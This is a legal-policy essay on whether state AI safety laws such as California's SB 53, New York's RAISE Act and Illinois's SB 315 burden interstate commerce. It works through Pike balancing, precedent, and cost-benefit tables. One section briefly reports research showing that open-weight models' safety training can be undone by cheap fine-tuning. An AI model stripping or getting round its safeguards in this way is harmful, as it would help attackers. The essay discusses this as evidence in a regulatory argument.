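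Perault and Ramaswamy object that a company could not comply with the laws they discuss by limiting its disclosures or audits to one state. This is true, but it matters less than they suggest. Publishing a safety framework costs a developer about the same whether the readers are in one state or fifty, unlike giving pigs more room, which costs a farmer more for each additional pig. For duties like publication, complying everywhere is usually the cheapest choice, so being unable to comply state by state adds little to the burden.

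If a company like Meta left a large state to avoid a rule about model weights it gives away, it would lose its advertising income there. No sensible company would do that, but the plurality did not require the choices to be attractive. It compared the farmers with Exxon, which had to either stop producing petrol or give up its 36 stations in Maryland.

The Texas developer has a stronger complaint because it has already stayed out of the state in every ordinary sense. Arnold & Porter considers a similar case, in which a state regulates an AI tool whenever people "use" it there, even if the developer never made it available to them. The firm thinks such a law would be more vulnerable under *Pike*, but that a challenge is relatively unlikely to succeed where a company can separate its markets, for example by geofencing.

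But a burden that developers cannot avoid may still be small. If a state required every developer in the country to fill in a one-page form, no developer could escape the duty, but it would hardly impede interstate commerce.

The Texas developer also has to show more than its own hardship. Bress wrote that *Pike* "protects the interstate market, not particular interstate firms", quoting *Exxon*. He found no substantial burden in *Flynt* partly because the gambling law affected only a small group of licence holders. Few developers train models large enough to be covered by the enacted AI laws, and fewer still have no customers in California or New York, so a court could easily regard them as another small group. The developer would do better to present evidence about its models' users, since thousands of businesses in other states may depend on one set of weights.

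### What compliance costs

In a September 2025 article, Perault and Ramaswamy, whose employer funds start-ups, combine these points into a broader argument against state AI laws. They claim that the laws impose large costs outside the state and that these costs fall hardest on "Little Tech", meaning start-ups and other small developers. They argue that these companies can neither avoid the costs nor pass them on, and that the laws also cause non-financial harm. They conclude that the burden may well exceed the local benefits, which they consider slight.

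The claim about large costs lacks numbers. Perault and Ramaswamy list the protocols, tests, disclosures and audits that various bills would require, but they do not estimate what these would cost a developer under New York's RAISE Act. Their only cost figure for an AI bill comes from a legislative committee, which thought California's AB 1018 might cost local government agencies "hundreds of millions of dollars annually statewide". That figure does not cover developers' costs, and AB 1018 is a proposal about discriminatory effects, not frontier safety. Arnold & Porter's memo gives no figure for SB 53 or the RAISE Act either, and both documents were written before Illinois passed SB 315.

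If a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold needed ten full-time employees to comply, at $400,000 each, it would spend $4 million a year, or 0.8% of its revenue. A cost of 9.2%, the figure in *Ross*, would be $46 million. The staffing numbers are invented, and revenue is not the same as production cost, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale. Illinois's yearly audits could add a good deal to the bill, but the companies with the heaviest duties would still need to show very high costs to match the pork producers, who lost. Bress used the same reasoning in *Flynt*, writing that if hundreds of millions of dollars in costs were not enough in *Ross*, the cardroom operators could not succeed either.

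A court should also count only the costs that the law adds. For a developer that would test its models and publish a safety framework anyway, these could include the costs of extra lawyers, faster incident reports, or tests that it considers useless.

### Start-ups and thresholds

Perault and Ramaswamy are more convincing when they say that paperwork tends to favour large companies. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. A start-up without a lawyer will find a new reporting duty harder to meet than Google will.

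But the computation threshold in the enacted AI laws exempts most start-ups, and the revenue threshold exempts the rest from the heavier duties. Perault and Ramaswamy were writing about an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which based its threshold on the cost of training, but even then few start-ups could afford to train the most capable models.

The exemptions do not fully defeat the argument. As computation gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold. Start-ups may also suffer indirectly if large developers release fewer weights for them to build on. This harm could matter under Roberts's approach in *Ross* because it affects the market as a whole. But a developer would need evidence that the law had caused companies to withhold models, not just that companies disliked the law.

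A law that favours established companies does not necessarily discriminate against interstate commerce. In *Truesdell*, an ambulance company challenged a Kentucky law that required new providers to prove a need for their services and let existing providers object. The Sixth Circuit accepted that the law might favour incumbents but found no discrimination against interstate commerce. Kentucky had approved 56% of out-of-state applicants and 55% of local ones. Perault and Ramaswamy worry that large companies could use AI laws to protect themselves against competitors from other states. A plaintiff making that argument would need to show that a law shifts business to in-state companies, which would be hard for SB 53 because its heaviest duties also fall on California's own large developers.

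### Who pays when the model is free

Gorsuch thought that many pork producers could pass on at least some of their costs to consumers, and that the producers had not plausibly alleged that consumers outside California would have to pay. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that many AI products have "no price to raise". OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others offer free versions of their models, and developers often give model weights away.

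A company that offers free access to a hosted model can usually recover its compliance costs from paying customers or advertisers. Perault and Ramaswamy acknowledge that judges might treat free access as merely a favoured "method of operation". They answer that New York could then end free access in every state. That would seriously harm the national market, but a duty to publish a safety document is unlikely to cause it.

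The Texas developer may have no other income from its model. Arnold & Porter thinks the developer might have more success if it could show that it had no feasible way to pass on its costs. The firm adds that the developer might also have to show that it could not switch to advertising or a proprietary model. A developer that releases weights to attract customers for its cloud service would find this difficult to show. A university laboratory or a charity might find it easier, but would probably not reach the computation threshold.

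A challenger can also benefit when a provider passes its compliance costs on to customers. If the provider charges the same price nationwide, most of the customers who pay for California's rules live outside California. Arnold & Porter considers a law among the best candidates for a *Pike* claim if its burden falls disproportionately on out-of-state consumers. But the firm means laws that cost an individual customer in Ohio substantially more than one in California, and a uniform price increase costs both the same.

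### Worse products and lost releases

Some of the harm that Perault and Ramaswamy describe is not financial. They argue that developers required to study catastrophic risks may neglect more ordinary safety problems, and that an assessment that counts risks but not benefits may discourage useful releases. Roberts took a similar concern seriously in *Ross*, where producers alleged that California's rules could make pigs less healthy. Arnold & Porter infers that at least four justices might consider nonfinancial burdens, while the others did not address the question. Perault and Ramaswamy's argument is reasonable in principle, but it requires evidence that a developer moved people from useful safety work to less useful compliance work.

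A law that prevents a release burdens interstate commerce more than one that requires paperwork. Perault and Ramaswamy warned that the original RAISE Act could stop a developer in Washington State from publishing an open model if a downstream company created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" in New York. This was their strongest example, since a lost release affects users everywhere and no price increase can make up for it. But New York rewrote the Act in 2026, and the three enacted laws now largely let developers decide whether to release a model under their own frameworks.

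William Jay, another lawyer on a16z's panel, objected to filing requirements like New York's disclosure statement, arguing that a company should not need a state's permission to operate in a national market. He acknowledged that the burden might not look very large if a court only compared it with the benefits. His objection is about how far a state's authority extends, so it fits better under the extraterritoriality rule.

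### How heavy are Laws A to E?

The five hypothetical laws impose different burdens, some of which a developer can avoid. The table covers only these burdens, which a court would still have to weigh against each law's benefits.

| | Main cost | Can a developer avoid it? | Strength of the burden argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law A: tests and a safety plan before any release, anywhere | Testing every covered model | Only by not releasing the weights | Strongest, if testing is expensive |
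| Law B: the same duties for every release by a company that does business in the state | Same as Law A | Yes, by giving up business in the state | Moderate |
| Law C: the same duties before offering weights to people in the state | Testing models offered there | Probably, by blocking downloads from the state | Weak if reasonable blocking is enough, otherwise close to Law A |
| Law D: liability for harm in the state | Damages, insurance and greater caution | Not by leaving, but reasonable care is a defence | Uncertain |
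| Law E: publication and reporting by a company that does business in the state | Staff and legal advice | Yes, by giving up business in the state | Weakest |

Developers have their strongest case against Law A because it applies to models that never reach the state. Law A also does badly on the last part of the *Pike* test, because the state could protect its residents with less burden on everyone else by adopting Law C, which exempts releases made only to people outside the state. A developer would still need to prove what the required tests cost. If the developer already runs those tests, Law A may add little more than a written plan.

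Law B covers the same work, but a company can escape it by leaving the state's market. After *Exxon* and *Ross*, a court that follows the plurality would probably hold the company to that choice, even if leaving would be very expensive. The company's best evidence would concern models it releases only in other states, since the rule adds costs there and may not benefit the regulating state's residents.

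The burden of Law C depends on how a court treats copies that enter the state despite the developer's efforts to keep the model out. If reasonable efforts are enough to end the duty, the developer can avoid it at a modest cost. If the developer is still responsible for a copy that someone carries across the border, it has to test every public release, and its argument against the law is nearly as strong as under Law A.

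Law D's burden is the hardest to assess in advance. A developer pays only if it was careless and its model causes harm in the state. But liability for a catastrophe could bankrupt almost any company, and the fear of a lawsuit might stop some developers from publishing weights at all. Still, developers already face ordinary negligence law in every state, so one more statute with the same standard adds little. They would have a better argument that the law burdens interstate commerce if it made them pay for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

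Law E, which is closest to the enacted laws, gives developers a very weak argument that it burdens interstate commerce. Its duties cost little compared with training a frontier model, and one framework can serve readers in every state. Illinois's SB 315 is more expensive to comply with because it requires audits. If a court applies California's SB 53 literally to companies with no business in California, developers couldn't avoid it by staying out of the state. Even then, a developer would have to show that writing and publishing these documents substantially burdens the national market, not just that the work is unavoidable.

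## The local benefits of a safety duty

If a developer shows that a safety duty substantially burdens interstate commerce, the court compares that burden with the law's local benefits. The law survives unless the burden is "clearly excessive", so the state does not have to show that the benefits are larger, and an uncertain benefit can be enough.

A local benefit is usually an improvement in the health, safety or welfare of the state's own people, and shielding local companies from competition does not count as one. Preventing a cyberattack on Illinois hospitals is plainly a local benefit. The difficult questions are how much evidence Illinois needs that a safety duty would help prevent such an attack, and how much of the benefit would go to people in Illinois.

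### What "putative" means

Because *Pike* refers to "putative" benefits, a state can defend a law by its expected benefits, without waiting for results. The word does not establish how closely judges should examine those expectations. Fox (2003), in *State Benefits Under the Pike Balancing Test of the Dormant Commerce Clause*, found the federal appeals courts divided on this. Most asked only whether a law had a rational connection to a legitimate goal, while others looked for a closer fit. Fox thought this choice nearly decided the outcome, since a judge who discounts the benefits is more likely to find the burden excessive. His survey is more than 20 years old, but *Ross* did not settle the question.

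### Iowa's trucks

Iowa's ban on 65-foot double trailers is the leading example of a safety law that failed for lack of evidence. Iowa allowed 55-foot single trailers and 60-foot doubles, and claimed that 65-foot doubles were more dangerous. A trucking company challenged the ban in *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1981. After a 14-day trial, the trial judge had found that the 65-foot doubles were as safe as the singles.

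The company had unusually good data from 1978, when its singles and its 65-foot doubles each covered 56 million miles on the same routes. The singles had 100 accidents, 27 injuries and one death, and the doubles had 106 accidents, 17 injuries and one death. Iowa could not produce a study showing a significant difference in safety, or a witness who thought the longer trucks were more dangerous overall. Its statistician admitted that his calculations were biased.

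The ban cost trucking companies about $12.6 million a year. It may also have caused accidents, because companies had to either use more trucks or drive further to avoid Iowa. Most of the extra accidents would have happened in other states. Iowa's transport director conceded this at trial but said his main concern was the people of Iowa.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for four justices, called the safety benefit "illusory". He also gave Iowa's judgment less deference than usual. Courts tend to trust a state's safety laws because local businesses share the burden and can complain to their legislators. But Iowa had exempted some of its own interests. It let border cities admit the longer trucks, for example, and let livestock trucks exceed the usual length limit for single-trailer trucks. California has a stronger claim to deference than Iowa because SB 53's heaviest duties fall on large companies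 based in the state. A state with no frontier developers would have a weaker claim.

Although Iowa lost, five of the nine justices took a view of safety evidence that favours states. Justice William Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, voted against Iowa because its real aim was to send traffic elsewhere. Where a law had no such aim, he thought, a court should ask only whether lawmakers could rationally have believed that it would work, given the evidence available to them. Justice William Rehnquist and the two other dissenters would have upheld the ban because its benefits were more than "slight or problematical". They objected to comparing a 65-foot truck with a 60-foot one, since almost any limit looks arbitrary next to a slightly higher one.

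AI developers could make the same comparison, since a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations may be no more dangerous than one trained with slightly less. On Rehnquist's reasoning, this would not undermine the threshold, because the question is whether regulating the largest models makes residents safer.

This deference to state safety laws went back decades. In 1938 the Supreme Court let South Carolina limit trucks to a width of 90 inches when every other state allowed 96. In 1959 it described a "strong presumption of validity" for highway safety laws, although it struck down Illinois's unusual mudguard rule because the mudguards had no safety advantage and created new hazards. A majority later adopted Brennan's warning against second-guessing "the empirical judgments of lawmakers" in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987).

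So a state probably needs some credible evidence of a benefit, but not proof that the benefit is more likely than not. It risks losing if the challenger brings strong evidence that the law achieves nothing and the state has no good answer. Developers can add that courts were especially deferential about highways, a traditional local concern, and that the highway cases are a poor guide to laws on training frontier models. Congress eventually settled the truck dispute itself. A National Academies report explains that a 1982 federal act required states to admit twin trailers on Interstate highways.

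### A harm that has not happened yet

Developers will say that catastrophic harm from released weights is speculative. Nobody can compile accident figures for it as the trucking company did. The state's best precedent is *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let Maine ban imports of live baitfish. Three scientists testified that shipments could bring in parasites or stray species that would damage Maine's lakes, but a fourth denied that the parasites posed any significant threat to wild fish.

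The Court held that Maine could guard against "imperfectly understood" risks even if they eventually proved negligible. It agreed with the trial judge that the state did not have to "sit idly by" until potentially irreversible damage had occurred or scientists agreed on the danger. Maine's ban openly discriminated against fish from other states, so it had to pass a much stricter test than *Pike*, and the Court still upheld it. A state with an even-handed AI law should need less evidence than Maine did.

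A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, just as a parasite that gets into a lake may be impossible to remove. If a state waits for the first disaster before it regulates releases, the dangerous copies will already be in circulation. But Maine had expert witnesses, a plausible account of how the harm would occur, and evidence of parasites in the dealer's own shipment. A state that claimed a risk of catastrophe without similar evidence would have a much weaker case.

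### The evidence on open weights

A state would argue that someone could use released weights to plan a biological attack or break into the computers that run a hospital or water system, and that its residents would be among the victims. It would need evidence that users can remove a model's safeguards and that the model would then help an attacker more than other available tools.

There is strong evidence that a model's safeguards can be undone. In 2024, Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training for less than 20 cents, and nobody has yet found a reliable remedy. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with small models, which withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology texts, far more than models with conventional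 safeguards. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

The evidence on added risk is more mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This supports the state's argument because users who download a model's weights may be able to remove such safeguards.

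OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) is more helpful to developers. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, the company fine-tuned one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined attacker might. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level. It was not a large advance on existing open-weight models, though it may have been slightly better at biology. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result applies to one model from August 2025. Developers have since released stronger ones. But the study is good evidence that an open release does not always add much risk.

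OpenAI could decide that release was acceptable because it had examined what an attacker could do with the weights. This helps to justify a duty to test. A state could reasonably want every frontier developer to do the same examination, without having to show that most releases are dangerous.

### Whether the duties would work

Even if the danger is real, a published framework may not reduce it. A company could fill the framework with vague promises, or run tests that miss a dangerous capability. No one has shown that frameworks prevent catastrophes, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because catastrophes are so rare.

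In *Edgar*, the U.S. Supreme Court took this kind of objection seriously. Illinois's takeover law required bidders to disclose more to shareholders. A majority thought the extra disclosures might not help much and called the law's protections largely "speculative". But a federal statute already gave shareholders similar protection, so the Illinois law added little. No comparable federal statute covers AI safety, so a state framework law can add more.

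The state can also penalise a company for skipping a test it promised in its framework, so the frameworks do more than inform the public. Incident reports might warn other developers of a problem in time for them to act. These are plausible, though indirect, ways to reduce risk, and a judge who follows Brennan would probably accept them. The lack of data would also make it hard for developers to prove that the duties achieve nothing.

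Foreign models are a harder problem for states, because stopping an American release may not stop an attacker who can get a comparable model from a Chinese company that ignores the law. Preska made a similar point about foreign websites when she blocked New York's internet law in *Pataki*. Maine faced a version of this objection because fish could swim in from New Hampshire. The Court replied that a state may act to reduce a risk even if it cannot eliminate it.

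That reply works when the law removes a meaningful part of the risk. It works less well if the foreign model is just as capable and easy to obtain, because stopping the American one may then bring almost no benefit. The law could even increase the danger if it pushed users towards models with weaker safeguards, much as Iowa's ban put more trucks on the road. The objection is weaker when the American model is well ahead of its foreign rivals, so a state has its best argument for regulating the most capable releases. That argument weakens for each model as others catch up.

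### Counting a state's share

Most of the people a safety duty protects live outside the state that imposes it. Suppose, for illustration, that released weights could lead to an attack that causes $500 billion of harm, including a value for lives lost, spread evenly across the US population. Suppose also that a testing duty lowers the yearly chance of that attack from 0.20% to 0.18% and costs developers and their customers $40 million a year. On average, the duty prevents $100 million of harm a year. If the state has 12% of the population, roughly California's share, its residents receive $12 million of that benefit.

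The duty's benefit is two and a half times its cost if the court counts benefits nationwide. If the court counts only the state's share, the cost is more than three times the benefit, and the developer can argue that the burden is clearly excessive.

The precedents favour counting only the 12%. *Pike* refers to local benefits, and the majority in *Edgar* held that Illinois had "no legitimate interest in protecting nonresident shareholders". About 27% of the target company's shareholders lived in Illinois, but the law would have applied even if none had. In *CTS*, the Court limited that statement when it upheld an Indiana takeover law that covered only companies incorporated in Indiana with a substantial number of shareholders there. Every use of that law therefore protected some residents. A duty on public releases is similar in this respect, because any public release can endanger people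 in the state. But *CTS* does not clearly allow California to count the benefit to Ohioans as a local benefit.

A state could still argue that its benefits are larger, or the relevant costs smaller, than this calculation assumes. A national disaster would hurt its residents through lost trade or a spreading epidemic even if the attack happened elsewhere, so 12% may be too low. The court might also leave out some of the costs that fall within the state. In *Ross*, four justices thought that the higher prices Californians would pay because of a law they had adopted were not a harm under the dormant Commerce Clause. If $10 million of the $40 million fell on Californian customers, the court would compare $30 million in costs with $12 million in benefits.

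A more ambitious argument starts from *Kassel*. Powell counted the extra accidents in other states against Iowa, so a court might also count in a law's favour the accidents it prevents in other states. A catastrophe would disrupt interstate commerce far more than a testing duty would, so the state could present the national benefit as a reduced burden on commerce instead of a local benefit. This seems fair, but a court would have to reconcile it with *Edgar*.

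The calculation is also very sensitive to the assumed reduction in risk:

| Reduction in the yearly chance of an attack | National benefit per year | State's 12% share | $40 million cost compared with the state's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | $10 million | $1.2 million | About 33 times as large |
| 1 in 5,000 | $100 million | $12 million | About 3 times as large |
| 1 in 500 | $1 billion | $120 million | One third as large |

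Counting only the state's share of the benefit changes the result of the comparison in the middle row but not in the other two, where the size of the risk reduction matters more than who receives the benefit. Nobody can estimate that reduction to within a factor of ten, so two careful experts could give a judge opposite answers.

### Why some justices would not do the sum

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *CTS* that this kind of weighing was "ill suited to the judicial function". A year later he compared it to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Gorsuch quoted the comparison in *Ross* to explain why he would leave such choices to voters and legislators. Jordan (2024) finds it unsurprising that the Court split over this part of the case.

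Roberts replied that judges cannot always avoid comparing unlike things. For example, they have weighed clean streets against the freedom to hand out leaflets, and a suspect's privacy against society's interest in surgery to recover evidence. The law professor Michael Dorf also criticised Gorsuch's reasoning in *Against Incommensurability in the Prop 12 Case and Beyond* (2023).

The benefits of AI safety laws may be easier to compare with costs than the benefits of the pork law were. Barrett's concern in *Ross* was that weighing a moral objection against "dollars and cents" would mean second-guessing voters. But government agencies routinely put a monetary value on deaths and property damage, the harms an AI safety law aims to prevent. A developer could therefore argue that Barrett should be willing to weigh costs and benefits in an AI case. This would help the developer overcome an objection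 that defeated the pork producers, but it would still have to show that the law's costs outweigh its benefits.

Barrett might not accept the argument, because the part of Gorsuch's opinion that she joined also treated health benefits as impossible to weigh against producers' costs. Even if a judge can express both sides in dollars, the table shows that the result may mean little. The judge would have to decide whether a duty reduces risk by 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000, which requires a forecast about technology and criminals. Brennan wanted to leave that kind of judgment to lawmakers.

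### Disclosure duties and a bar on release

Disclosure duties are cheap, but their benefits are indirect. A bar on release can prevent harm more directly, but it costs much more because users in every state lose the model. On the same illustrative assumptions, the in-state benefits of a disclosure duty costing $6 million a year would cover its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000. A bar that cost users $1.2 billion a year would have to lower that chance by 1 in 50. The state does not need to break even, because the law fails only if its burden is clearly excessive, but it would need much better evidence for a bar than for a disclosure duty.

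A state could have evidence of local benefits if it barred the release only of models that tests had found dangerous. SB 1047 would have prohibited a release only if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the law's most burdensome part would have applied where the benefit was greatest. A ban on all open-weight frontier models would be much harder to defend, because it would also stop releases like gpt-oss, for which the best available evidence showed little added risk.

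Under *Pike*, courts also consider less burdensome alternatives, so a developer facing a bar on release could propose a hosted release, or a release with safeguards that resist tampering. The state could accept the first and still stop the weights from becoming public. It could reject the second if the safeguards were unproven, since the Court held in *Taylor* that a state does not have to rely on "new and unproven means of protection". It is difficult to think of a much lighter alternative to a disclosure duty that would give the state the same information.

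Laws A and C, the hypothetical duties to test weights before release, fall between a disclosure duty and a bar on release. Testing alone does not stop a dangerous release, but a developer that finds a serious problem has a reason not to publish, especially since it could be liable if it did. When Law A covers a release made only to hospitals in Dallas, the regulating state gets almost no benefit to weigh against the burden, unless those weights are likely to leak.

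Law D, which makes developers liable for harm in the state, largely avoids the problem of the 12% share. The developer pays only for local harm, so its potential liability rises and falls with the danger to residents. But Law D prevents harm only if the prospect of paying damages makes developers more careful, and greater liability may not deter a developer that lacks the money to pay for a catastrophe.

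## Conflicting state rules and foreign developers

A safety duty that is easy to meet in one state may be harder to meet when several states have their own versions. Lawyers disagree about whether this is already happening. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois had added to an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine called the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized" and thought they amounted to a national standard in practice.

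People use "patchwork" to describe three different problems with state rules. Two states' rules may contradict each other, so that a company breaks one by obeying the other. One state's rule may be stricter, so that a company can satisfy both by following it. Or both states may require nearly the same paperwork, which the company has to file twice. Courts have taken contradictions most seriously, but they have also struck down a rule that companies could have followed in every state.

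### Trains, mudguards and takeovers

In *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Arizona's limit on the length of trains. Arizona allowed no more than 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars, while freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125. To comply, a railway could run short trains everywhere, or break up long trains at the Arizona border and reassemble them after they had crossed the state. The law professor Kenneth Karst, in *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona 325 U.S. 761 (1945)*, reports that the limit forced railways to run 30% more trains in the state and cost them a million dollars a year.

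The Court struck the limit down by seven votes to two. It said that a railway wanting to avoid the delays would have to follow the lowest limit on its route, so the strictest state would control trains in the others. It also found Arizona's safety case weak, because more trains meant more accidents. The need for uniformity counted heavily against Arizona, but the Court still weighed the law's burdens against its benefits.

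In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court considered state rules that contradicted each other. Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones, which at least 45 states allowed. The trial court found that this made it impossible to use the same equipment in both Illinois and Arkansas. A trucking company could change the mudguards at the border, but that took time and money, and the curved ones were no safer. The Court ruled against Illinois, though it described such cases as "few in number".

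*Eliminating State Law "Obstruction" of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, distinguishes the train-length case from the mudguard case. Railways could comply with every state's law by running short trains, but no single mudguard was legal in every state.

In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), the Court accepted that inconsistent regulation could be a reason to strike down a state law but found no inconsistency in Indiana's takeover law, which covered only companies incorporated there. The Court reasoned that if every state did the same, "each corporation will be subject to the law of only one State". AI safety laws have no such rule for choosing one state, so California, New York and Illinois can all regulate the same model. States could agree to let each developer follow the law of its home state, but developers might then move to the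 most lenient state.

It is unclear how much these cases help outside transport. Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that a separate test for inconsistent rules survives *Ross*. But a piece in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that Chief Justice Roberts and three other justices refused to confine this line of cases to transport, and describes the internet as a natural subject for them. A judge who rejected a separate test could still treat contradictory state rules as evidence of a heavy burden under *Pike*, though duplicate paperwork is much weaker evidence.

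### The three enacted laws side by side

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 contain these duties for large developers:

| | California | New York | Illinois | How to satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that an incident has occurred | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred | Report to all three within 72 hours |
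| Safety framework | Describes the developer's approach to ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it handles the same ten topics | Same as California | Publish one detailed framework |
| Changes to the framework | Yearly review; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Same | Same | Follow one timetable |
| Risk summaries for internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same, but the regulator must agree to another schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Send one summary every three months |
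| Risk summaries at release | Published in the transparency report | Same | Same, but in a machine-readable format | Use a machine-readable format everywhere |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 | Hire an auditor |
| Federal rules accepted instead | For incident reporting only | For incident reporting only, with copies of reports to the state | For the whole act, but only if the federal rules also require audits | Use them where the state has approved them |

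CSIS gives Illinois's usual reporting deadline as 15 days, but the bill sets it at 72 hours. *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), which the Illinois Senate Republicans published after the governor signed the bill, also gives 72 hours.

None of these duties contradicts another. Suppose a developer learns on Monday morning that one of its models has helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and nobody is in further danger. It has until Thursday morning to tell New York and Illinois, and well over a week longer to tell California. If it sends all three states the same report on Wednesday, it meets every deadline. The Illinois audit adds real expense, but neither of the other states prohibits audits.

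The states could have reduced the duplication further by letting a developer comply by following another state's law, but none of the three laws does this. The clauses on federal rules will help only if suitable federal rules exist, and a developer that chooses to rely on those rules and then breaks them also violates the state law.

The laws may also diverge over time. New York's regulator can add reporting and publication requirements, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine who is covered. A bill in Michigan, HB 4668, would base its threshold on the cost of computation instead of the amount. Companies might then have to check which models each state's law covers, which would add work but would not make the laws contradictory.

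The New York State Senate's text treats outsiders differently in one exception, which covers academic research on AI only at accredited colleges and universities "in New York state". A private university in Texas could therefore bring a discrimination claim that commercial developers could not. The exception has little practical effect for now because universities rarely have enough computing power to train a frontier model.

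### A contradiction in a single file

The enacted laws in New York and California do not prescribe how to train a model or what it must answer. They therefore do not create the conflict claimed in Frazier's *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), that a developer cannot train models that comply with New York's mandates and California's expectations at the same time. A state could create this conflict, however, by regulating a model's behaviour.

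Suppose Illinois banned anyone from offering a model that would write code to exploit known flaws in hospital software. Suppose also that Texas, hoping to help security researchers find and fix such flaws, banned models that refused to write the same code for lawful research. No model could satisfy both laws when a researcher asked for the code.

The provider of a hosted model could filter requests from Illinois but not those from Texas. It would then comply with both laws in the great majority of cases without changing the model.

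If Illinois requires a model to refuse a request that Texas requires it to answer, every copy in one of the two states will break that state's law, because the downloaded weights are the same in both. A copy running offline cannot reliably determine which state it is in, and its user can remove any location check the developer adds.

The developer could publish two versions. In an article published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that even the richest laboratories cannot afford to train a model to two standards. That may be true of rules that affect the whole training run, such as different limits on the training data, but a developer can cheaply fine-tune a finished model to change what it refuses. Keeping each version in its own state is harder than fine-tuning it.

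If Illinois and Texas both accepted reasonable efforts as compliance, the developer could obey both laws by offering each version in one state and blocking downloads from the other, even if some copies crossed the border. If either state held the developer responsible for every copy run there, the developer could be sure of complying only by not publishing the weights.

A court would still have to decide which law to strike down. That was easier in *Bibb* because Illinois was out of line with almost every other state, and the mudguards it required did not improve safety. With one state on each side, Illinois and Texas could each blame the other for the conflict. A court should be reluctant to invalidate a law merely because another state has passed the opposite one, since Texas could then defeat any Illinois safety rule by forbidding what it required. It would be sounder to compare each law's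 benefits with the burden it adds, which would make the law with weaker safety evidence more likely to be struck down.

Contradictions about what developers must publish are easier to resolve, because the three enacted laws let developers redact published documents where necessary to comply with other laws. If Texas made it illegal to publish certain results of biological weapons tests, for example, a developer could probably leave them out of its California report. The clause in the Illinois General Assembly's text may be narrower, because it refers to "State law", and the capitalized "State" means Illinois elsewhere in the bill. But all three states also allow redactions that are necessary for public safety, which would often cover the same information.

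### The argument for one national rule

Many critics think AI development needs a single national rule even if state laws don't contradict each other. The idea goes back to *Cooley v. Board of Wardens*, a Supreme Court case from the early 1850s about harbour pilots. The Court distinguished subjects that need a uniform rule from those that need local variety, and it put pilots in the second group because harbours differ.

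Frazier and Thierer place AI among the subjects that need uniform rules. In their R Street Institute article, they point out that a finished model is a set of files with no fixed location, and that a small change in training can alter its behaviour everywhere in lasting and unexpected ways. By contrast, a state's rule on car assembly need not change how companies assemble cars elsewhere.

This argument is good against state rules on training but much weaker against the enacted laws, because a developer can publish a framework and report incidents without changing its model. Frazier and Thierer acknowledge that New York and California moderated their bills before passing them, but they still object to those states setting a standard for laboratories elsewhere.

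Frazier has since developed a broader constitutional theory for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Under his "obstruction doctrine", a state law is invalid if it closes off a national market, fragments a subject that needs a uniform rule, or hinders a sustained federal initiative. He intends it to succeed where an ordinary dormant Commerce Clause claim might fail after *Ross*, because courts would decide whether a law undermines the conditions for a functioning union instead of weighing its burdens against its benefits. He thinks New York's RAISE Act fragments a subject that needs uniformity and that SB 1047 would have closed off a market.

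The doctrine's main precedent is *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland. Oregon approved the service, but Washington refused because it thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Louis Brandeis concluded that the main purpose of Washington's law was to prevent competition, not to make the roads safer or preserve them. That reasoning does not apply well to the RAISE Act, because New York does not consider whether the country already has enough AI models, and a developer that completes the paperwork can compete as before.

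*Southern Pacific* gives Frazier better support. Congress had declined to regulate train lengths, and the Court still struck down Arizona's limits. But the railways had proved large costs and cast serious doubt on the safety benefit. Developers have not yet produced similar evidence about the enacted AI laws. Frazier presents his doctrine as a starting point for research and admits that each of its three parts rests on a few cases, so a trial judge would have little reason to prefer it to *Pike*.

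The dormant Commerce Clause would not necessarily produce a national rule, because a court can strike down New York's law but cannot write a replacement. Frazier accepts that the result may be "no rule at all" where Congress has no power to act, and the same would be true for as long as Congress chose not to act. This may appeal to people who want less regulation, but it does not help those who want one safety standard in place of several.

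### Why courts might leave this to Congress

Congress, unlike the courts, can set one threshold and one reporting deadline, create a regulator, and decide whether states may add stricter duties. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, Justice Gorsuch mentioned in *Ross* that pork producers had been asking Congress since 2015 to displace state laws like California's. A judge who shares his outlook could tell AI developers to keep lobbying Congress.

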